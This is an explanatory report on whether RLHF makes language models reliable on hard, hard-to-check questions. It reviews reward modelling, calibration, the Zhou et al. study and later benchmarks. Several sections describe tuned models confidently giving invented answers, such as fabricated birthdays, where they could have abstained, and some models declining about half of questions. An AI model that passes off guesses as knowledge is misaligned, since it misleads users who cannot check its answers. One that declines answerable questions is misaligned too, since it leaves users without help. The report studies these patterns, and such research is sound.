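# Whether reinforcement learning from human feedback makes language models reliable on hard questions

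## How human feedback training works and what reliability means

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce answers that score highly on a reward learned from human judgements. Developers apply it after the model has learned from an enormous amount of text. It became widely known when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the method to problems whose goals are hard to specify. RLHF suits such problems because people can usually pick the better of two replies, even though no formula defines a helpful one. Few researchers doubt that RLHF makes models more useful to talk to, but researchers disagree about whether it makes them reliable on hard questions, especially when the people judging the answers cannot tell which ones are correct.

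In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the first author of their paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all wrong, since his birthday is in autumn. No rater (a person who judges answers to produce training data or to evaluate a model) took part in this test, but suppose one had a few minutes to choose between "15 June" and "I don't know". She could not check the date, but she might prefer it because it is specific and in the requested format. Her choice would then look the same in the training data as one made by someone who knew the answer.

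### The training pipeline

Developers first pretrain a neural network on a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The result is the base model, which continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert shows this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B, a base model from Meta, continued with George W. Bush and then ran on about the governor of Florida, an executive order and the numbering of the year 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a tuned model that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base, named Bush, gave his dates in office and stopped. Both outputs contain the correct name, and tuning changed the text around it.

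The invented birthday originates in pretraining too. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, in an idealised setting with error-free training text, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of those facts that occur exactly once in the text. If a fifth of birthdays occur only once, the base model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. It makes few errors on the capitals of countries, which occur many times. Raters therefore do not create this kind of error, though the later stages of training can remove it, leave it unchanged or make it worse.

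The next step is instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example requests with good answers. Much of the later work follows the method of InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers, then trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers on some 13,000 prompts. Imitation teaches the model what form an answer should take. But someone has to write each answer first, which is slow, and contractors can't write good answers to questions that none of them understands.

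Developers therefore turn to comparisons. For InstructGPT, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers yields six pairs, and a ranking of nine yields 36. The team collected rankings for about 33,000 prompts. Developers use comparisons because, as Lambert puts it, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. That is true of many tasks, but not of the birthday question.

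Several details of the InstructGPT set-up affect how well those rankings can serve as evidence of truth. Ouyang and colleagues chose their contractors with a test of sensitivity to the preferences of different demographic groups and of skill at spotting harmful text, neither of which is subject expertise. Of the prompts, 45.6% asked the model to generate a piece of writing, and only 12.4% were open questions. Where helpfulness conflicted with truthfulness or harmlessness, the team prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues consider quite high for such a complex task. But this agreement doesn't show that the rankings were accurate, since two raters can both believe the same wrong date when a model states it confidently.

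One problem is that a rater's comparison can mean different things. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes raters who extend the designers' own judgement to new cases, raters who provide evidence about some fact, and raters who exercise a kind of authority as representatives of the public. A rater needs no credentials to choose between two poems about an optimistic goldfish (Lambert's example), but needs to know a date if their choice is to serve as evidence that the date is right. Both choices appear in the training data as "A over B".

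From these pairs developers fit a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The link between the number and the raters is a formula for paired comparisons that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two answers to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their rewards, and P is the probability that a rater picks A. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. P is 50% when the rewards are equal, 73% when r(A) is 1 higher than r(B), and 88% when it is 2 higher. P depends only on the difference between the rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. InstructGPT's reward models correctly predicted 72.4%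 of the choices made by the raters they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by other raters, about as well as the raters predicted each other.

The formula has no term for whether A is true. Truth affects the reward only as far as it affects what raters prefer.

In the last stage, policy optimisation, developers adjust the language model itself so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

In this objective, x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, and r(x, y) is the score the reward model gives that answer. E is the average over many prompts and answers. π is the policy, the usual reinforcement learning term for the model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible answer. π₀ is a frozen copy of the starting model, normally the instruction-tuned one. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average, over answers drawn from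 π, of the logarithm of the ratio of π's probability for the answer to π₀'s, and it is zero when the two models are identical. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) still presents RLHF with these two formulas.

The KL penalty is needed because a reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it has seen, and a language model that drifts too far from its starting point can get high scores for bad answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that, at the optimum, the probability of each answer is proportional to its starting probability times e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is the weight of the penalty. A small β can therefore turn a moderate preference among raters into near-certain behaviour. In the birthday example, suppose the starting model gives a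 confident date and "I don't know" equally often, and 73% of raters prefer the date, which corresponds to a lead of 1 in reward. The optimised model then gives the date 73% of the time with β at 1, 88% with β at 0.5, and more than 99.9% with β at 0.1. Real training runs stop short of the optimum, so these figures show the direction of the pressure but not its usual size.

This stage also uses no human labels. Ouyang and colleagues ran it on 31,000 prompts, and the reward model alone scored the answers.

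Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, rearranges the formula for the optimum to express the reward in terms of how far the model's probabilities have moved from the starting model's. Developers can then fit the language model directly to the raters' comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The term "preference training" covers RLHF, DPO and any other method that trains on which of two answers a rater preferred. All of these methods would train the model on the rater's choice about the birthday.

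Commercial developers usually repeat these stages. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes production training as a process in which teams keep updating their preference data, test prompts and reward models. Lambert now counts preference training as one of three components, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which a program computes by checking an answer against a known solution, a test suite or a proof checker. A measurement on a commercial model therefore usually reflects the combined effect of all this training, and only experiments that vary one stage at a time can isolate the effect of human feedback.

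### Right, wrong and no answer

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024), in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, classify a model's responses as correct, avoidant or incorrect. They found that tuned models often give wrong answers where earlier models gave none. Avoidance covers any response that doesn't answer the question, including refusals, evasions and base-model output that drifts off topic. Abstention is narrower and means declining to answer because of uncertainty. A drop in avoidance can therefore be an improvement if the model is producing less garbled text, or a loss if it is saying "I don't know" less often.

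Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. It does not distinguish wrong answers from abstentions, a difference that matters to users. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, was right on 24%, wrong on 75% and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22%, wrong on 26% and abstained on 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate, but only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right, compared with nearly half for the newer model. The comparison shows why all three rates are needed, but it does not show the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI does not trace the difference to any single change in training.

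Most people would rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI's published guidance for its models uses the same order. How much worse a wrong answer is than no answer depends on the use. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented meaning for an acronym does less harm than an invented load limit for an elevator.

### Calibration

A model can also answer and signal how sure it is, either in words or through the probability it assigns to its answer. Calibration is the match between that confidence and the actual rate of being right. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a calibrated model that makes 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.8 gets 80 of them right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average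 confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin weight in proportion to the number of answers in it:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N the number of all answers, acc(b) the share of right answers in the bin and conf(b) the average confidence there. Here is an invented model that answers 100 questions:

| Average confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × weight |
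|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.65 | 10 | 6 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 0.75 | 20 | 13 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.020 |
| 0.85 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 40 | 30 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.080 |

The last column adds up to an expected calibration error of 0.14. On average, the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy by 14 percentage points, and the gap is largest where its confidence is highest. An unweighted average of the five gaps would be 0.11, because it would count the ten low-confidence answers in the top row as heavily as the forty high-confidence answers in the bottom row.

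The measure has weaknesses. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) notes that the original definition leaves the choice of bins open, and this choice can change the result. If a model is 10 points too confident on half of its answers and 10 points too unsure on the other half, putting them all in one bin gives an error of zero. A model can also be well calibrated without knowing anything. If it answered every birthday question with a random date and added "there is about a 1 in 365 chance that this is right", it would be almost perfectly calibrated, and at least it would not mislead its user. The invented model in the table, which gets 68 answers right, could bring its error to zero by attaching a confidence of 0.68 to every answer, but its confidence would then no longer separate its better answers from its worse ones.

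### Whether errors fall where people expect them

Even a model with many faults can be safe to use if people know where the faults lie. Zhou and colleagues give addition as an example. Early language models failed at "20 + 183", and because everybody knew this, nobody used them for addition. Later models could add numbers of 50 digits or more, so people began to trust them as calculators, but the same models would sometimes fail on "Add 3913 and 92". The models had become far more accurate, but users could no longer tell in advance which sums to check. Zhou and colleagues measure this predictability by testing whether errors concentrate on the items that people consider difficult.

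Some researchers instead use "reliability" to mean getting the same result from one run to the next. *Beyond accuracy*, a study of twelve models as tools for automating medical assessment, found that several were flawless on one run and failed outright on another. Repeatability is useful but not enough on its own. A model that always gave 15 June as Kalai's birthday would be repeatable, but it would be more misleading than the one that gave three different dates, because asking twice would no longer reveal that it was guessing.

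### Hard to answer and hard to check

In this report, a hard question is one that the model often gets wrong. A hard-to-check question is one on which raters, with the time and knowledge they have, often cannot tell right answers from wrong ones. A question can have either property without the other, but people tend to confuse the two because hard questions are often hard to check as well.

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
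|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | The capital of France | A simple sentence to translate into Finnish, when the rater reads no Finnish |
| Hard for the model | A long anagram | The birthday of a little-known person |

Zhou and colleagues used the anagram "elmtweoascnednkg". By their scale, which they calibrated on human expectations, about 97 in 100 people would fail to solve it. Yet anyone shown the answer, "acknowledgements", can check its sixteen letters in under a minute. The model may fail such a question nine times in ten and the feedback will still be sound, because the rater rewards the one success and rejects the failures. With the Finnish sentence, the rater chooses by little more than how the answers look, but the damage is limited as long as nearly all of them are right. The dispute about RLHF is sharpest over questions like the birthday, which combine both problems. Most of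 the candidate answers are wrong, and the rater has to choose among them by features other than truth, such as format, fluency and an air of certainty.

Hard questions become easier as models improve, and answers become easier to check when raters get more time, more expertise or better tools. If models improve faster than raters' ability to check them, raters will be unable to judge a growing share of the models' answers.

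### Reliable compared with what

Human feedback can "restore" a model's reliability only if the model had it before and lost it, and whether that happened depends on the kind of reliability. Calibration may be one such case. Kalai and colleagues argue that next-word training itself pushes a model towards calibrated probabilities, so later training could damage the base model's calibration. Some skills can also be lost. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their models worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French, and that mixing ordinary pretraining text into the last stage undid much of the loss. Human feedback can't restore facts that the base model never learned, such as a person's birthday.

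The same result can look good when the tuned model is compared with its base model and poor when it is compared with what a user needs, so the comparison has to be stated each time. On tasks such as summarising a given text, InstructGPT put in information that was not in the source 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3. That is a large improvement over the base model, but an error rate of about one in five is still far too high for a lawyer who needs summaries without inventions. Raters could also check these tasks against the source text, so the figures don't show how the same training performs on a question like the birthday one.

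## The study that found tuned models replace non-answers with wrong answers

Zhou and colleagues put the same questions to 32 language models and sorted about 4.2 million answers into correct, avoidant and incorrect. They reported in *Nature* in September 2024 that tuned models give more right answers than base models but also many more wrong ones, because the tuned models answer questions on which the base models produced nothing usable. The study is good evidence for this pattern but much weaker evidence about RLHF, since fewer than half of the tuned models had gone through RLHF.

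### The models and the questions

The models date from 2020 to 2023 and come from three families: OpenAI's GPT, Meta's LLaMA, and BLOOM, built by the open research project BigScience. Nine of the tuned LLaMA and BLOOM models have a base counterpart with the same size and pretraining.

| Family | Base models | Tuned models | How the developers tuned them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 4 | 6 | Two with supervised training only, four with RLHF; the latest three also have safety tuning and an output filter |
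| LLaMA | 7 | 3 | RLHF together with supervised safety tuning |
| BLOOM | 6 | 6 | Supervised training on many tasks, no RLHF |

The study tested every model on five kinds of question. There were 3,142 additions of numbers with up to 100 digits, 1,570 anagrams of words with 3 to 20 letters, and 2,341 geography questions about which city is the most populous within a given distance of another. The science questions were multiple choice, with 1,000 at elementary level and more than 500 at graduate level. The fifth kind was 730 text transformations, such as extracting a patient's prescriptions from a long medical history and listing them alphabetically. The team gave the models each question in 15 wordings, taken from or modelled on textbooks, exams and the internet. They ran every model at temperature zero, where it always picks the most probable next token, and scored the output with simple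 text-matching rules.

Zhou and colleagues needed a scale of expected difficulty to test whether models fail where people expect them to. In S1, the first of two human studies, people recruited online judged how hard the questions were, and the team looked for a simple feature of each question that tracked those judgements. The best feature was the number of carries for additions, the number of letters for anagrams, and how little known the city is for geography. For transformations it was a mix of text length and the number of edits needed, and the science questions already came with human ratings. The team then converted each feature to a score from 0 to 100, representing the percentage of people the participants would expect to fail. Unscrambling "efe" scores 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 scores 35, and naming the most populous city within 27 km of Toronto scores 92. Most participants were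 not experts, so many questions cluster near the top of the scale, and Zhou and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

### What the tuned models did differently

Tuned models were right more often, and their answers depended less on how a question was worded. The stability measure is the average of two rates. The first is how often a model that got a question right under one wording also gets it right under another of the 15 wordings, drawn at random. The second is how often a failure remains a failure after the same change. GPT-3 davinci, the largest GPT base model, could answer a fair number of easy questions, but only with carefully chosen prompts. The later GPT models gave much the same result under most wordings, although rephrasing still changed the outcome on some questions for each of them. Stability improved less in the LLaMA models.

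Avoidance fell drastically from GPT-3 ada, the smallest GPT base model, to text-davinci-003, the first GPT model in the study with RLHF, and wrong answers increasingly took its place. Avoidance rose a little with GPT-3.5-turbo, then almost disappeared in GPT-4. BLOOM followed the same pattern, and so did LLaMA, though less strongly.

If a model avoided questions it was likely to get wrong, it would decline to answer more often as questions got harder. Zhou and colleagues found only weak signs of this, in the last three GPT models and a few LLaMA models, and only on some benchmarks. In other cases, the rate of non-answers stayed flat, or rose at first and then levelled off while errors kept increasing.

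The models were also unreliable on easy questions. Expected difficulty correlated strongly with accuracy for nearly every model and benchmark, but a strong correlation isn't enough for someone who wants to use a model's answers without checking them. If accuracy fell evenly from 90% on the easiest questions to 10% on the hardest, the rank correlation with difficulty would be perfect, yet one in ten answers to the easiest questions would still be wrong. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how close each model came to succeeding on everything up to some level of difficulty and failing beyond it. Tuned models did worse than base models on this measure. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even at the lowest level of difficulty. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5-turbo mainly on medium and hard questions, with no clear gain on easy ones except in science, where it was almost perfect up to medium difficulty.

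The second human study, S2, tested whether people notice such errors. Participants marked each model output as correct, avoidant, incorrect or unsure. Zhou and colleagues found safe regions, where the models seldom erred and people seldom missed an error, only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, the two benchmarks that take the least knowledge to check. On the other benchmarks, participants could recognise that a question was hard, yet they still often marked wrong answers to hard questions as correct instead of choosing "unsure". Someone comparing two answers for a reward model, with no more expertise than these participants, would have much the same difficulty.

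Press figures for S2 need some care. Futurism reported that participants misjudged answers between 10 and 40% of the time, while SiliconANGLE (2024), in *Even as larger AI models improve*, gave 10% for easy questions and 40% for hard ones. Zhou and colleagues plot the errors across the whole range of difficulty, so 10 to 40% is best read as a rough span. They describe their measure as a share of all outputs that attempted an answer, so it rises when models make more mistakes, even if people are no worse at spotting them. It shows how exposed users are to mistakes they don't catch, whereas the false positive rate would divide by wrong answers only, to give the share of them that people accept as right.

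### Measuring answers given without knowledge

To summarise the trade between silence and error, Zhou and colleagues take only the questions that a model did not get right and ask what share of them it answered anyway:

incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect)

They call this ultracrepidarianism, an old word for giving opinions on subjects one doesn't know about. The figures below are invented, and each row covers 100 questions.

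| | Correct | Avoidant | Incorrect | Right among answers given | Incorrect / (avoidant + incorrect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20 | 50 | 30 | 40% | 37.5% |
| Tuned model | 35 | 5 | 60 | 37% | 92% |
| Better tuned model | 65 | 5 | 30 | 68% | 86% |

The first tuned model answers 45 questions that its base model avoided. The net result is 15 more right answers and 30 more wrong ones, which doubles the number of wrong answers. Accuracy rises from 20% to 35%, which would look like clear progress on a leaderboard, but a user who receives an answer is slightly less likely to have a right one than before.

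The third row shows why the ratio can mislead on its own. This model turned 45 non-answers into right answers and made no new mistakes, yet its ratio more than doubled because avoidance shrank. Zhou and colleagues' conclusion still holds, since they also report the plain share of wrong answers, which rose markedly from the base models to the tuned ones.

### How much of the change comes from RLHF

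Of the fifteen tuned models, eight had no RLHF. Six of those are the BLOOMz models, which BigScience made from BLOOM by supervised training on many tasks phrased as instructions. They also gave fewer non-answers and more wrong answers. Instruction tuning can therefore cause this shift even without RLHF. This is not very surprising, since the examples the model imitates all contain answers.

Comparing the GPT models can't show how much of the shift from non-answers to wrong answers was due to RLHF. OpenAI trained text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002 on human-written answers and on the best outputs of its own models, then used RLHF for text-davinci-003, and added safety training and a filter for GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Even text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 may differ in more than RLHF, since Zhou and colleagues could not list the training data or computing power used for either.

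That leaves three pairs, the LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and their chat versions. Within each pair the pretraining is identical, and Meta used RLHF for the chat version. But Meta combined RLHF with supervised safety training, so even these pairs do not isolate its effect. The shift from avoidant to wrong answers was also less pronounced in the LLaMA family than in GPT. When Zhou and colleagues separate the effect of tuning from the effect of size, they draw one trend through all the tuned LLaMA and BLOOM models, and twice as many of those models lack RLHF as have it. *UniKnow* (2025), which tested how models handle questions inside and outside their knowledge, offers some support. It found that chat and instruct models had reliability scores similar to or lower than those of base models, though that comparison does not isolate RLHF either.

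Model size also contributes. Among the base models, which had no tuning, those trained with more computing power gave considerably more wrong answers. Part of the difference between GPT-3 ada and GPT-4 would therefore probably have appeared without human feedback.

When base models "avoided" a question, they mostly produced text that nobody could read as an answer. Some of this unusable output reflects the test itself, because base models respond badly to questions phrased as instructions, a problem that affects every comparison between base and tuned models. Zhou and colleagues found that tuning shifted avoidance from unusable output towards statements that the model does not know. They call this a positive trend, though an inconsistent one and too small to make up for the overall drop in avoidance. Tuned models may thus have explicitly abstained more often while avoiding fewer questions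 overall. Desmarais (2024), in the Euronews article *New AI models are more likely to give a wrong answer*, nearly reverses this finding by reporting that earlier models would say they could not find the answer or needed more information.

Still, anyone can see that garbled text is useless, which is not true of a fluent mistake. A person who asks for the largest city near Altea and gets a list of further questions will look elsewhere, but if she gets the name of the wrong city, she may book a hotel there. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats this as a choice for whoever runs the service, who has to state whether avoidance counts as a failure, and how bad a failure, before anyone can say that one model is more reliable than another. If garbled output and wrong answers count equally, the tuned models in the study were better because they were right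 more often. They were worse only if a wrong answer counts as sufficiently worse than no answer.

In the invented example, the first tuned model gives 15 more right answers than the base model and 30 more wrong ones. If a right answer earns 1 point and a non-answer earns 0, the tuned model scores higher as long as the penalty for a wrong answer is less than half a point.

### Incentives and outside reactions

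Zhou and colleagues think the pattern is avoidable. They trace it to what developers were aiming for. Developers wanted high scores on benchmarks, which reward getting more questions right but not getting all the easy ones right. Developers also wanted models to look diligent by always saying something meaningful. Zhou and colleagues note that tuning has usually penalized hedging, and they object to some developers' stated aim of building assistants that are "never evasive". Kalai and colleagues later extended the point about benchmarks, arguing that scoring by accuracy alone encourages guessing in general. Training data may also contribute, if developers keep adding harder examples that outweigh the simple ones.

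The researchers propose changing the training objective so that it rewards models for failing where people expect failure and penalizes errors that people tend to accept. This would require much larger collections of human judgements about difficulty and about model outputs than exist now. According to Futurism, José Hernández-Orallo, who co-wrote the study, also suggested a simpler measure, in which a chatbot replies that it doesn't know when a question is above a set threshold of difficulty. But the tuned models in the study showed little sign of recognising which questions were difficult, so a developer would have to supply the threshold.

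Other researchers mostly accepted the measurements but questioned how widely they apply. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Worsens the reliability of large language models, such as generative AI* (2024), Andreas Kaltenbrunner of the Open University of Catalonia said that anagrams, long additions and distances between cities are unusually hard for language models and that few people use them for these tasks. Josep Curto, of the same university, called the work rigorous but noted that its participants were not experts and that it did not include newer models. Pablo Haya Coll of the Autonomous University of Madrid noted that *Nature* had received the paper in June 2023, fifteen months before publishing it.

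The most important omission was reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer. OpenAI had released the first of them, o1-preview, about two weeks before the paper appeared. Zhou and colleagues say they did not cover such models. Haya Coll tried o1-preview on example prompts from the paper that GPT-4 had failed and saw a significant improvement.

### Easy questions and later models

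To address the age of the models in their study, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published an online document with examples from newer systems. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" but then answered "mummy" instead of "yummy" for "myyum". Llama 3.1 405B also failed on "yummy". On questions from the hardest 1% of the benchmarks, o1-preview and o1-mini often worked for 50 to 140 seconds and then gave a wrong answer when they could have declined. The team acknowledges that the examples are anecdotal, and chose them to make a point. They prove that these failures still happened in 2024, but not how often. Haya Coll's test is also selective, but in favor of newer models, because it used questions that GPT-4 had failed, where a successor has the most room to look better.

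In a larger study of the mismatch between human and model difficulty, *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models*, Tuck and Verma (2025) tested models on 58 Spelling Bee puzzles from the *New York Times*, in which players form words from seven letters and must use the central one. They tested three model families (Qwen3, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-mini) in 39 configurations that varied in model size and how long the model could think. They had results from 10,000 human players for each puzzle, so they could measure difficulty by people's actual success, whereas Zhou and colleagues had relied mainly on expectations. The correlation between human difficulty and the models' misses was between 0.28 and 0.42, where 1 would mean that people and models find the same words hard in the same order. Among Qwen3 models of the standard design, larger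 ones matched the human order no better than smaller ones.

In puzzles where "data" was a valid word, 91% of players found it, but the models missed it 94% of the time. The weaker models, 30 Qwen3 configurations that each found less than a quarter of the valid words, don't fully explain this. All 39 configurations tried the five puzzles that included "data", and a miss rate of 93.8% leaves only 12 successes in those 195 attempts. Even if all 12 came from the nine Claude and GPT configurations, those still missed the word in 33 of their 45 attempts. The human figures are probably slightly inflated, because the puzzle's website offers hints. The study provides no evidence about wrong answers, because a miss in this game is an omission from a list. It also included no base models, so it can't show whether tuning made the mismatch between people and models better or worse.

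Models are not good at predicting what people find difficult either. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) compared models' estimates of how hard test questions are with how students did on them. GPT-5's estimates correlated at 0.34 with the students' results, and the older GPT-4.1's at 0.44. The models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the students' results. A model that misjudges what people find difficult would have trouble warning a user that it is about to fail on something that looks easy.

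Models sometimes fail on easy questions because they remember harder ones. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere changed famous logic and mathematics puzzles so that the answers became trivial. Reasoning models of the time solved the originals well but tended to fail on the trivial versions, in ways that suggested they had memorised solutions. *KCSAT-ML* (2026), which uses nationwide error rates from the mathematics section of South Korea's university entrance exam, found that longer thinking changes which questions a model solves, with gains among the hardest and signs of overthinking elsewhere.

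By late 2026, Google DeepMind had a benchmark for easy questions, Humanity's First Exam, which measures how often models answer them correctly every time. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the leading model, from a rival company, scored 92.4%. This is far above the LLaMA models, which could not reach 60% on the easiest questions, though the two tests are not directly comparable. It still falls short of the error-free region that Zhou and colleagues were looking for. In 2022 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the gap between human expectations and model performance might shrink over time. The AlphaGalileo press release *Large artificial intelligence language models, increasingly unreliable* contrasts his prediction with the results of 2024, but it looks better now than it did then.

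### Reliability over 24 months of releases

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent test of whether reliability has kept up with ability. It covers agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a customer database. The team tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent attempted 165 general assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and 26 simulated airline service requests from τ-bench five times. Other researchers had already removed airline tasks with faulty answer keys. The team also reworded the instructions five ways, made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked the agents afterwards how confident they were.

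Their overall score averages consistency between runs, robustness to these disturbances, and predictability, which depends on how well stated confidence matches success. Over 24 months of releases, the score improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. The score made moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA.

Some of this lag comes from the way the score works. For each task, the consistency of outcomes is

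(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that solves a task in all five runs gets 1, and so does an agent that fails all five. Four successes give 0.36, and three give 0.04. An agent that used to fail a task every time and now solves it three times in five has become more capable, and its consistency on that task has dropped from 1 to 0.04. For an airline that wants to know what its software will do tomorrow, this is a sensible way to count. It does mean that progress on hard tasks can lower the score for a while before raising it.

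Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, most clearly in Anthropic's Claude models, but agents did not consistently get better at assigning higher confidence to the tasks they solved than to the ones they failed. This ability generally improved on τ-bench but showed little improvement on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the newest models. A user could therefore trust an agent's average confidence more than before and still not know which of its GAIA answers to check.

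Most models handled broken tools well, but rewording an instruction still caused many to fail, though the newest generally did somewhat better. Models are also sensitive to wording in simpler settings. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) found that the score of GPT-5, the most reliable model it tested, fell by 18.3% under subtle variations of the prompts. Some variations changed what the prompt required and made the task a little harder, so wording does not explain the whole drop.

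Rabanser and colleagues used only two benchmarks, with a single software set-up for each, and tested finished commercial models, whose training combines RLHF with much else. Their results are evidence against the idea that models automatically become more reliable as they improve, but they can't show whether human feedback holds reliability back.

### Newer counts of right, wrong and no answer

Several newer tests repeat the three-way count, mostly on factual knowledge, and the results on this point have changed. *KGHaluBench* (2026) sorts answers about people, places and other entities into those that match the facts, hallucinations, and abstentions. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models, both matched the facts on 38.8% of questions. Llama hallucinated on 30% and abstained on the rest, while Gemma hallucinated on nearly 59% and hardly ever abstained. By Zhou and colleagues'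 ratio, Llama scores 49% and Gemma 96%. Developers can evidently change how often a model answers when it doesn't know, without changing how much it knows.

Models can also decline to answer too often. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of the questions in the same test, which protects users from errors but gives them little help.

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a test of knowledge in academic and professional fields. Its "hallucination rate" is effectively the same ratio, the share of wrong answers among the questions a model does not get right. The lowest rate in the testing firm's current results (Artificial Analysis, *All evaluations*) is 4%, for two versions of Google's Gemini 4, which means that they decline about 96% of the questions they do not get right. GPT-4, which almost never declined to answer in Zhou and colleagues' study, would have been near the other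 end of the scale, though that study used different questions. Tuned models therefore do not have to replace non-answers with wrong answers, which was a feature of one generation of models and the way their developers trained them.

LFM3-1.7B, a model small enough to run on a phone, comes next in the same ranking, at 8%. It can't know very much, and it presumably gets its low rate by declining to answer most questions. The most accurate model on the test is Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, with 79% correct. In its overall index of model ability, Artificial Analysis (2026) weights accuracy on this test at 10% and avoiding hallucination at 5%, so a developer who cares about the index now has some reason to let a model say that it doesn't know, and about twice as much reason to make it know more.

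## Whether tuning raises accuracy or only brings out what the model knows

Zhou and colleagues found that tuned models gave more correct answers than base models. The learning hypothesis is that tuning adds something the base model lacked, such as facts or reasoning skill, while the selection hypothesis is that it only changes which of the model's existing answers comes out. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows how selection could work. Asked for the capital of Toledo District, in Belize, a base model answered Belmopan, the national capital, with some prompts and Punta Gorda, the correct answer, with others. Training that made the model settle on Punta Gorda would raise its accuracy without adding any knowledge.

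If tuning adds knowledge or skill, the tuned model should correctly answer some questions that the base model never gets right. If tuning only selects among answers the base model can already produce, the tuned model should still get all of those questions wrong, and the improvement should come entirely from questions that the base model sometimes gets right. In that case, a well-chosen prompt should improve the base model about as much as tuning does.

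RLHF can make a rare answer common. Suppose the base model gives Kalai's birthday correctly once in 1,000 answers, and the correct date earns a reward 1 higher than any other answer. If the penalty weight β is 0.1, the formula given earlier multiplies the odds of the correct date by about 22,000, so the optimised model gives it about 96% of the time. If the starting probability is one in a billion, the same reward raises it only to about one in 45,000, and an answer with probability zero stays at zero. In practice, the model also has to produce the correct date during training, and raters have to prefer it.

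### The first results, 2022 and 2023

In March 2022, Ouyang and colleagues reported that their InstructGPT models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular falsehoods. The results were just as strong on the questions that the test's creators had not picked to fool GPT-3. But besides the losses described earlier, RLHF made the models worse at HellaSwag, which tests common sense about everyday events.

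Two other findings from the same work also suggest that tuning brings out what the model already knows. Raters preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model is unlikely to have known more facts, so raters presumably preferred its answers for another reason, such as doing what the prompt asked. InstructGPT could also sometimes follow instructions in languages other than English and answer questions about computer code. Its tuning data contained very little of either, so most of that ability must have come from pretraining.

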